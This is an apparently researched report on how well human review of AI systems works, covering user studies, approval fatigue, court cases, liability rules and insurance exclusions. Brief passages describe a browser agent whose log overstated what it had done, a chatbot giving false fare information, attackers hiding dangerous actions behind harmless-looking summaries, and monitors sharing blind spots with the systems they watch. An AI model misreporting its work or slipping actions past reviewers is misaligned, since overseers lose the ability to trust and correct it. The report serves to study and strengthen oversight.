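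*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

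In the second study, the researchers tried to design a better display and compared three summaries of what the agent had done. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart mainly shows the process.

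In the third study, a new display based on the requirements list helped people find errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were. A firm that measured only speed and user satisfaction would have considered the new display a success.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or make a payment. After dozens of harmless requests, users may start to click "approve" without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell AI agents, named it as a core vulnerability. It also describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers who flood a reviewer with requests or hide a dangerous action behind a harmless-looking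 summary.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. In its example, a user whose agent asks for five approvals reads each request, but a user whose agent asks for three hundred is tired by the end and approves a malicious action near the bottom of the queue. The paper concludes that designers should treat human attention as limited and reserve it for the actions that most need it.

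That makes a decision gate on every action hard to defend as a safety measure. It also creates a legal difficulty, because a firm that gates only risky actions must rely on its software to recognise them. If the software classes a harmful payment as routine, no one reviews it.

### What a reviewer adds to 1,000 decisions

Suppose a bank's system makes 1,000 loan decisions and gets 20 wrong. An officer reviews them all, corrects half of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the 980 sound decisions. On average, the review removes 10 errors and adds 9.8, so it only reduces the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 19.8.

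The result depends heavily on how many errors the system makes. The table changes only that number and keeps the officer's performance the same.

| System's errors per 1,000 | Errors caught | Sound decisions overturned | Errors after review | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9.0 | 59.0 | 41.0 fewer |
| 50 | 25 | 9.5 | 34.5 | 15.5 fewer |
| 20 | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 | 0.2 fewer |
| 10 | 5 | 9.9 | 14.9 | 4.9 more |
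| 2 | 1 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 more |

Review reduces the number of errors only when the system's error rate is above *f* / (*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of sound decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns. In this example, the threshold is 0.01 / 0.51, or just under 2%. For a system that makes two errors in 1,000 decisions, the officer could overturn no more than about one sound decision in 1,000 without increasing the number of errors. If the officer grows careless as errors become rare, *c* falls and the threshold rises. At the 39% catch rate in the programming experiment, it would be about 2.5%.

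The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 refusals by a health insurer's software are wrong, and a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as paying for an unneeded treatment. A reviewer with the officer's error rates would then prevent about as much harm as they caused. If a wrong refusal did fifty times as much harm, the review would be clearly worthwhile. This is a good argument for the American state laws that require a clinician only for refusals.

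Review can also help with future cases. A bank officer who notices that the system keeps misreading self-employed applicants' income can have the error fixed for everyone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from correcting single outputs. But systemic oversight doesn't require a person to see every case, so reviewing a well-chosen sample might give the bank the same benefit.

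### Green's case against oversight rules

In a 2022 article on government algorithms, Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and found that they rested on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can provide it, as *Humanwashing* quotes him. Having a reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency can blame the reviewer, who may have had no realistic chance of noticing the problem. Green concluded that these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

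Green wanted an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people could oversee it as the agency proposed, before putting it into use. His argument leads to banning harmful systems that people can't oversee, not to letting them decide alone, so it offers little support to firms that want to remove their reviewers.

His criticism is strongest against rules that require only that a person be present. The county staff who resisted wrong scores show that some reviewers do protect people, and a government that abolished review before putting something better in place would leave those people worse off. Rules that specify the reviewer's information and authority, as in Britain and Colorado, address part of his objection, but they don't require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

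### Does using agents erode the skills that oversight needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think the problem will get worse with time. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. A programmer who lets an agent write all the code gets less practice, and so becomes worse at spotting the agent's mistakes. New programmers may never acquire the skill.

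The paper also describes how careless approval could affect the agents. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of good work and train the next model on it, they may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make users check even less. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed product.

The best direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the study covered only a few months after the tool's introduction.

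Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts while the user tries to keep up, and that agents are improving too fast for users to form settled habits. They also consider the objection that well-aligned agents won't need supervision, and reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such alignment and that training on the approval of tired users wouldn't produce it.

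The first reply is weaker than it looks because rapid improvement, while making it harder for people to adapt, may also leave them fewer errors to find. The loan example shows that the number of errors matters as much as the reviewer's skill. Skill loss is most serious where the system's errors are rare and disastrous, because someone must then take over with little recent practice.

### Ways to make reviewers better

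Since better displays alone have not raised accuracy much, several proposals try to change how reviewers work. Mitchell and colleagues collect the following from earlier research:

- Reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's.
- They regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- Employers rotate them between tasks and enforce breaks.
- Training teaches them which errors to expect and how to notice their own fatigue.
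- Employers don't set output targets that reward quick approval, and don't let anyone who gains from an approval give it.

The paper doesn't test these measures on people who supervise agents. It also cites early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, so users may resist the measures.

Feedback may also help. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues saw the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could account for some of the improvement, but the result still suggests that reviewers should find out what they missed. At work, they rarely do unless a customer complains.

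The most promising proposal is to review fewer cases and choose them better. Suppose the bank's system flags the 100 loan decisions it is least sure about, and these include 15 of its 20 errors. If the same officer reviewed only those 100, 7.5 errors would be corrected and 0.85 sound decisions spoiled. About 13 errors would remain, compared with almost 20 after a review of all 1,000. With a tenth as many files to review, the officer could also spend longer on each.

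The MRI study supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found a range of AI outputs that was especially likely to mislead clinicians. They estimated from the existing data, without running a new trial, that hiding the AI's diagnosis in those cases would reduce automation bias by 41.7%.

Targeted review fails when a system is confidently wrong. If only 4 of the 20 errors were among the flagged cases, about 19 would remain after review. A bank can check for this by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged decisions. In the EU, the ban on solely automated decisions may still lead the bank to review every case, even where that is less accurate.

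### Checklists or experiments

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight, but a regulator can't tell from the software whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing this.

An auditor using a checklist confirms, for example, that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has had suitable training and a warning about automation bias. This is quick and cheap, but a firm could pass even if its reviewers approve everything. The warning is especially weak evidence that review works. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had heard that the automatic check was incomplete, and they still missed most of the hidden errors.

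In an experiment, reviewers work with the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. This tests what the law is meant to achieve, but it requires money and research expertise, and results from hiring may be of little use in medicine. It isn't clear how often a firm would have to repeat the test after updating the model or replacing staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

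A cheaper experiment is to plant known errors in the reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer catches. The firm has to intercept those cases before they affect anyone. It also needs to record how often the reviewer overturns sound decisions, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. In the loan example, review could either help or do harm within that range. With 200 planted errors and 100 caught, the range narrows to about 43–57%. A large bank could reach 200 planted errors by pooling its reviewers' results, but a small employer with one recruiter could not.

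Firms could also monitor the reviewers. Short review times are a warning sign, especially if they stay short when cases get harder. Eye movements and heart rate seem less useful, since neither reliably showed whether the programmers would catch an error. But reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a file open while they do something else. Mitchell and her co-authors add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

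Colorado's rules go some way towards demanding proof, because an employer that wants to fall outside the act needs evidence that its reviewer exercised judgment. But that evidence shows how the reviewer worked, not whether the review improved the decisions, so an employer could have excellent records of careful reviewers who make the decisions worse.

### Regulators look beyond the human in the loop

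Some financial regulators have started to doubt that individual approvals are the right safeguard. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. The version on the publisher's Japanese site names Iosco, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the FSB. That version reports the regulators' warning that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage generative AI, and that a firm must make someone responsible for the whole process.

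In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be needed. She also raised the possibility of automatic circuit breakers that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

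These officials still support human oversight. According to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), the FSB's draft guidance of 10 June lists it among sound practices for financial firms, alongside clear accountability. The guidance is out for consultation, and Breeden's speech did not change any rules. If regulators take this approach, a bank could run an agent without a decision gate but would need a responsible manager, preset limits and some monitoring.

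Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that holding people responsible makes sense only if they can foresee and control the risks. A manager may be able to do neither for an agent that chooses its own methods and runs on another company's model. The paper notes that the Mills Review, a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, recognises this possible gap. Making a manager answer for the agent is a strong reason for the manager to limit what it can do, but doesn't provide the means to understand it.

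Members of an industry group that advises British regulators discussed automated supervision of AI systems in February, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). One member thought that errors might become so numerous and hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's components in real time, not just its outputs. Other members warned that a kill switch could do damage, for instance by stopping payments across the financial system. The minutes record the members' own views, not the Bank's policy.

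Mitchell and colleagues would use software to support reviewers. Automatic checks could handle anything that needs no judgment, and a "guardian agent" could alert users when they seem to have stopped paying attention. Breeden wants central banks to use agents in their own monitoring too, perhaps using a simulated copy of the financial system.

An automated monitor doesn't get tired after three hundred approvals, but it can share the blind spots of the system it watches, particularly if both run on the same model. A monitor that wrongly blocks 1% of sound actions would also stop about 10,000 in every million, and if each one goes to a person for approval, the reviewers will soon be as tired as they were without the monitor.

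## What courts and regulators have charged for

How much pressure accountability puts on a firm depends on what the firm pays when its system goes wrong. In several of the best-known cases, the firm would have paid the same if an employee had approved the output, which suggests that these cases don't support the forecast that systems without built-in human oversight will be penalised.

### Air Canada's chatbot and Rite Aid's cameras

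In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. But Air Canada's policy ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

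Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. No employee had checked the chatbot's answer, but the ruling didn't depend on that. The tribunal said it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

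Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The software sent alerts to staff, who followed customers, told them to leave or called the police. The software therefore affected customers only when staff acted on its alerts, but Rite Aid had trained its staff poorly and didn't track how often the matches were wrong. In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle, all for matches to the same photograph.

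In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. It also made the company delete the images and any software built from them, but imposed no fine. The FTC treated the practice as unfair because it caused harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid. The FTC also complained of poor training and monitoring, so weak oversight counted against Rite Aid even though every store had a human in the loop.

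### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the fortnightly earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records, spread evenly over the year. If the two didn't match, it demanded money back. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost the job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. Government staff had previously investigated such mismatches, but the scheme left recipients to disprove the debt with old payslips.

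In 2021 a federal judge found that the Australian government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and approved a settlement under which it paid A$112 million in compensation. The government also refunded about A$751 million and dropped its remaining claims. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million after a public inquiry uncovered new evidence of what officials knew.

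Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not modern AI, and averaging income in this way had no basis in law. A debt that an official calculated by hand using the same method would have been just as unlawful, but removing the staff allowed the government to repeat the error hundreds of thousands of times. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might need new legislation. Nobody with the authority to stop the scheme acted on the warning.

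### The Tesla verdict

The largest American award over a missing oversight component came in August 2025, when a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The case arose from a crash in April 2019, when George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. According to Insurance Journal, McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone and drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

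The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features, listed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026):

- a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane

The camera is an oversight component because it is meant to keep the human overseer watching. Tesla's marketing had also played down the driver's role. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that the judge's pretrial opinion mentions a 2016 video with a statement that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

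Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed. The Chamber of Commerce argues in Tesla's support that these features weren't customary in 2019, that buyers wouldn't have expected them, and that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with both a driver camera and a map-based limit since 2017, which weakens the first point. The third is stronger, since it is unclear how much automatic braking would have helped a driver who was accelerating. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the punitive damages because the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

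The appeal matters well beyond this crash. The car news site Electrek estimates that claimants suing Tesla could win up to $14.5 billion. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems failed in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### Workday and UnitedHealth

Workday's main defence in the lawsuit over its hiring software is that people made the decisions. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday, and alleges that its AI disadvantages older applicants. The central claim is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally.

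A recruiter's involvement doesn't defeat such a claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) assumed for the sake of argument that Workday's system can't reject anyone by itself. The claim survived because the plaintiffs allege that the AI takes part in the decision, which covers more than automatic rejection. Someone whose application the software rated a "low" match could therefore join the case.

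Workday lost three more rulings in 2026. Judge Rita Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law (HR Dive). In June she allowed nationwide claims under California law (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal early (Law360 docket page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

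On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse a class action and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also argues that each employer's recruiters choose whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

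Workday's argument suggests how real human decisions could save a firm money. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a class action for about 1.5 million women, largely because local managers had made their own decisions on pay and promotion. An algorithm that every employer uses can be the common policy that the women couldn't show. The 2025 order treated Workday's recommendation system as such a policy at the preliminary stage. If recruiters really make the decisions, applicants may have to sue individually, which most won't do.

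In the UnitedHealth case, patients' families allege that the insurer broke a promise by using its nH Predict software in place of doctors to deny coverage. The software is meant to estimate how long patients need care after leaving hospital. A spokesperson for Optum, part of the same group, said the tool is not used to make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

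Federal law blocked several of the claims against UnitedHealth. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that the rest survive because UnitedHealth told members in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. The question is whether the company kept its word. An insurer that had not said who decides would not face this particular claim, even if it used the same software in the same way.

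The order requires UnitedHealth to hand over records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It also cites a Senate report's finding that the company's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it adopted the software. The increase is circumstantial evidence because it doesn't show whether doctors or software made the decisions. In May, the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) listed December 2027 as the date the case was expected to be ready for trial, but a *Scheduling Order* (2026) in September began moving some deadlines again.

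### What each penalty was for

The table adds the Dutch fine against Uber, which concerned automated suspensions of drivers.

| Case | Sum | Legal ground | Human nominally in control? | What the penalty attached to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada (2024) | C$812 | Negligent misrepresentation | No | False information |
| Rite Aid (2023) | No fine; five-year ban | Unfair practice | Yes, store staff | Harm and weak oversight |
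| Robodebt (2021, 2025) | A$587 million, plus refunds | Settled claims over unlawful debts | Mostly no | Harm |
| Tesla (2025) | $243 million, under appeal | Defective design and poor warnings | Yes, the driver | Harm, with missing driver monitoring among the alleged defects |
| Uber (2026) | €825 million, under appeal | Ban on solely automated decisions; failure to inform drivers | No | Missing human review and missing information |
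| Workday | Nothing yet | Disparate impact | Yes, recruiters | Harm, if proved |
| UnitedHealth | Nothing yet | Breach of contract | Disputed | A broken promise, if proved |

Only the Uber fine directly punishes the absence of human review, and it was possible because the GDPR already required that review. Uber's software wasn't an AI agent, though, and there appears to be no judgment or fine from 2026 against a firm whose agent acted without approval, for example by making a payment or deleting data. Courts may not have reached such cases yet, since the UnitedHealth suit began in 2023 and is still at least a year from trial.

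### Liability where no law requires oversight

A firm can owe damages for running an AI system without human oversight even if no statute requires that oversight. Under negligence law, a firm is liable if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody suffers harm as a result. An American judge, Learned Hand, suggested a formula for reasonable care in 1947. A precaution is required if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

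Suppose an AI agent pays invoices, and one payment in 1,000 causes someone a $5,000 loss, for an expected loss of $5 per payment. A reviewer who catches half of the bad payments prevents $2.50 of that, so if review costs $2 per payment, a firm that skips it may be negligent. If the reviewer catches only 39%, as the programmers did with hidden errors, review prevents $1.95 and skipping it looks reasonable. Courts rarely calculate this precisely, but they do consider how dangerous the activity is and how cheaply the firm could have made it safer. The weaker the evidence that human review works, the easier it is for a firm to defend leaving it out.

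California's Assembly Bill 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system acted autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the blame. The act creates no new right to sue. Its practical effect may be modest, because a tribunal may reject the autonomy argument anyway, as the Air Canada ruling shows.

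Connecticut has a similar rule for employers, in force since 1 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any American state. California's rule is broader in that it isn't limited to discrimination claims against employers.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes producers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The person harmed must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must presume a defect if:

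- the producer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

If a product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove their case, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The producer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

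The second presumption could make a lack of oversight expensive. A medical device that nobody can override might breach Article 14 of the AI Act once that duty applies, and an injured patient could then ask the court to presume a defect. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used only for work. A person who loses a job or is refused a loan can't use it, even though Europe's oversight rules matter most for those decisions.

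The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped in some of these cases by making it easier to sue firms for careless use of AI. For high-risk systems, it would have let courts presume that a provider's fault caused the harmful output, and a design that didn't allow effective human oversight would have counted as one such fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claimants who rely on negligence depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

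The directive's withdrawal also weakens an alternative to mandatory oversight. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argued that lawmakers should rely mainly on liability. They wrote that AI systems produce too many results for people to check them all, and that checking a sample may miss rare but serious errors. Even when a reviewer notices an error, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Liability lets a firm choose whichever fix works best, such as retraining the system. But liability gives firms an incentive to prevent harm only if injured people can prove their cases, which the directive would have made easier.

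### When the reviewer takes the blame

A human in the loop can protect a company without protecting anyone else. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators mainly blamed the driver's inattention, but also faulted Uber for not guarding against the boredom and complacency that come with watching an automated system. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

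In the Tesla case, the jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, which reduced Tesla's compensatory damages by about $86 million, to about $43 million. If nobody had been responsible for driving, Tesla might have owed the full $129 million. The punitive damages against Tesla were larger than the $86 million reduction.

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on Futurium, a forum hosted by the European Commission, calls this arrangement "human-as-shield". Its example is a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift, which over eight hours leaves about 29 seconds for each. According to the post, the signature makes the radiologist liable even though no real review took place. The arithmetic is persuasive, but the post cites no judgment in which a hospital escaped liability this way.

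Whether a human reviewer protects a company from liability depends partly on who employs the reviewer. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, so a bank can't avoid a claim by blaming its own loan officer. A company benefits more if the reviewer is a customer, an independent professional or another firm's employee. Workday is trying to benefit this way by pointing to its customers' recruiters. A company in this position might welcome a reviewer for legal reasons but care little whether that person catches mistakes.

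Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta argues that fault should depend on who could actually control the decision, not on who signed it. As Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) summarises the argument, a person has effective control only if they:

- have access to the relevant information
- understand how the system works
- have a real possibility of disagreeing with it
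- have the power to intervene

A court would also have to consider whether the person used that control. The radiologist with 29 seconds per reading can formally intervene but has hardly any chance to disagree, so their signature alone wouldn't establish fault.

Silva Urdaneta, who compares Spanish and French law, doesn't think blame should then pass automatically to the hospital or the software company. The court must find out who controlled the conditions that mattered, such as the workload or the way the software displayed its results. The claimant must also show that the poor oversight caused the harm. If a careful radiologist would have missed the tumour too, the lack of time may have made no difference. Courts can sometimes instead compensate a patient for losing a chance of a better outcome.

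This approach would remove much of the legal benefit of having a nominal reviewer, and Colorado's test for whether a reviewer exercised judgment works similarly. But it would make lawsuits longer and costlier, since an injured patient may know nothing about staffing or software settings beyond the name on the report. Without a presumption in the patient's favour, a fairer rule about fault could leave more people without compensation.

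### How large and how likely are the penalties?

For small individual losses, the expected penalty is close to zero. Suppose an airline's chatbot answers a million questions a year and gets 10,000 wrong. If one misled customer in 500 goes to a tribunal and half of them win C$812, the airline pays ten awards a year, totalling C$8,120, or less than one cent per answer. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that about 0.2% of members appeal denied claims, which is a similar rate of challenge.

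If lawyers bring a group action for all 10,000 customers and have a 5% chance of winning the same amount for each, the expected cost is C$406,000, or about 41 cents per answer. This is 50 times the expected cost without a group action, even though the chatbot's error rate is the same.

Even a large group settlement can cost little per decision. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform during the period the case covers. If each of 15,000 claimants received $10,000, the total would be $150 million, or about 14 cents per rejected application. The cost per application that the AI scored would be higher, since many employers don't use the disputed features. Robodebt cost the government far more, about A$1,360 in compensation for each person affected, on top of the refunds.

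In some places, regulators don't make up for the lack of private claims. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires bias audits and lets the city fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025, state auditors reported that the city had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. A European regulator's fine against Uber was far larger, but it took years to impose.

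A firm whose system makes many small decisions therefore has only a weak reason from the courts to add a reviewer. The risk is much greater if one failure could kill someone, or if the same error could affect hundreds of thousands of people who can sue together. Having a reviewer approve each decision might help with the first risk if the reviewer has time to act. For the second, a firm would usually gain more from checking the system's rule before putting the system into use.

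## What insurers, buyers and investors charge for

An insurer can raise a firm's costs at the next renewal and a customer can refuse to buy, while a lawsuit can take years to produce a penalty. But many of the new insurance terms apply whether or not a person oversees the system.

### Verisk's three exclusions

Most business insurance policies still don't mention AI. If a firm's software injures somebody, an ordinary liability policy pays unless another term rules the claim out. Insurers call this "silent AI", and it accounts for more than 90% of their exposure to AI risks, according to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*

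American insurers now have a standard way to opt out. In January 2026 the data company Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes policy wording for much of the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. This insurance covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of independent insurance agents, describes the forms:

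- CG 40 47 excludes all three kinds of claim if they arise out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage under policies for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can "create content or responses", such as text, images or code. A claim need only arise out of such a system to fall within the exclusion. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. A later claim could still be excluded.

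Human approval isn't part of this test. Suppose a builder's AI drafts the load calculation for a balcony, an engineer signs it, and the balcony collapses. CG 40 47 could still exclude the claim. But if an unsupervised warehouse robot with a simpler, non-generative model hits a visitor, the exclusion probably doesn't apply, although an insurer might argue that the model creates "responses".

If the engineer had calculated the load independently, the builder could argue that the collapse arose out of a human mistake. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* notes that courts interpret exclusions narrowly, in favour of cover. The argument would be much weaker if the engineer had only signed the AI's calculation, but doing the calculation twice would use up most of the time the AI saved.

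The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional services and the managers of employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the wording, which excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Its definition of AI includes systems that make predictions or decisions, not only generative AI. The exclusion also lists inadequate AI policies or training and promises made by a chatbot, which would include a case like Air Canada's. It applies regardless of how well a firm's staff review the AI's work.

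### How many insurers use the exclusions

Insurers had filed 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, and 2,369 were in force, according to the review that Rosanes reports. There had been none in mid-2025. These figures count filings rather than policies, and one insurer can file the same form in many states. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may use only for its riskiest customers, or never. Seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the AI exclusions in the filings it describes, which are from the first months of 2026.

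Nobody seems to know how many customers have lost cover. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice-president who helped write the forms, told Claims Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A co-founder of Testudo had predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells replacement cover. Insurers have a reason not to adopt them, since a customer whose renewal offer contains a broad exclusion can go to a competitor. National Mortgage News' *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings* adds that some insurers may feel they understand AI well enough to keep covering it.

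Marsh, one of the largest insurance brokers, opposes broad AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and described claims so far as very limited (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In Britain, some insurers are adding wording that expressly covers AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because new policies will develop as they did for cyberattacks.

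If the exclusions became more common, firms might use less AI, but they would have little reason to add approval steps, because those steps wouldn't restore their cover.

### Where a reviewer improves the terms

Professional liability insurance offers better evidence for a market penalty. *Insuring the AI Age* (Lior and Madhok, 2025), by a law professor and an analyst at the insurance broker WTW, reports that underwriters generally favour a human in the loop for critical decisions. Some insurers cover fully autonomous systems, but often with lower limits or strict conditions. Insurers may also ask whether a person can override the system, or make human review a condition of cover. A firm that skips a required review may get nothing when it claims. The paper also lists possible exclusions, including "lack of oversight" in technology firms' policies and unsupervised use of AI in professionals'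 policies.

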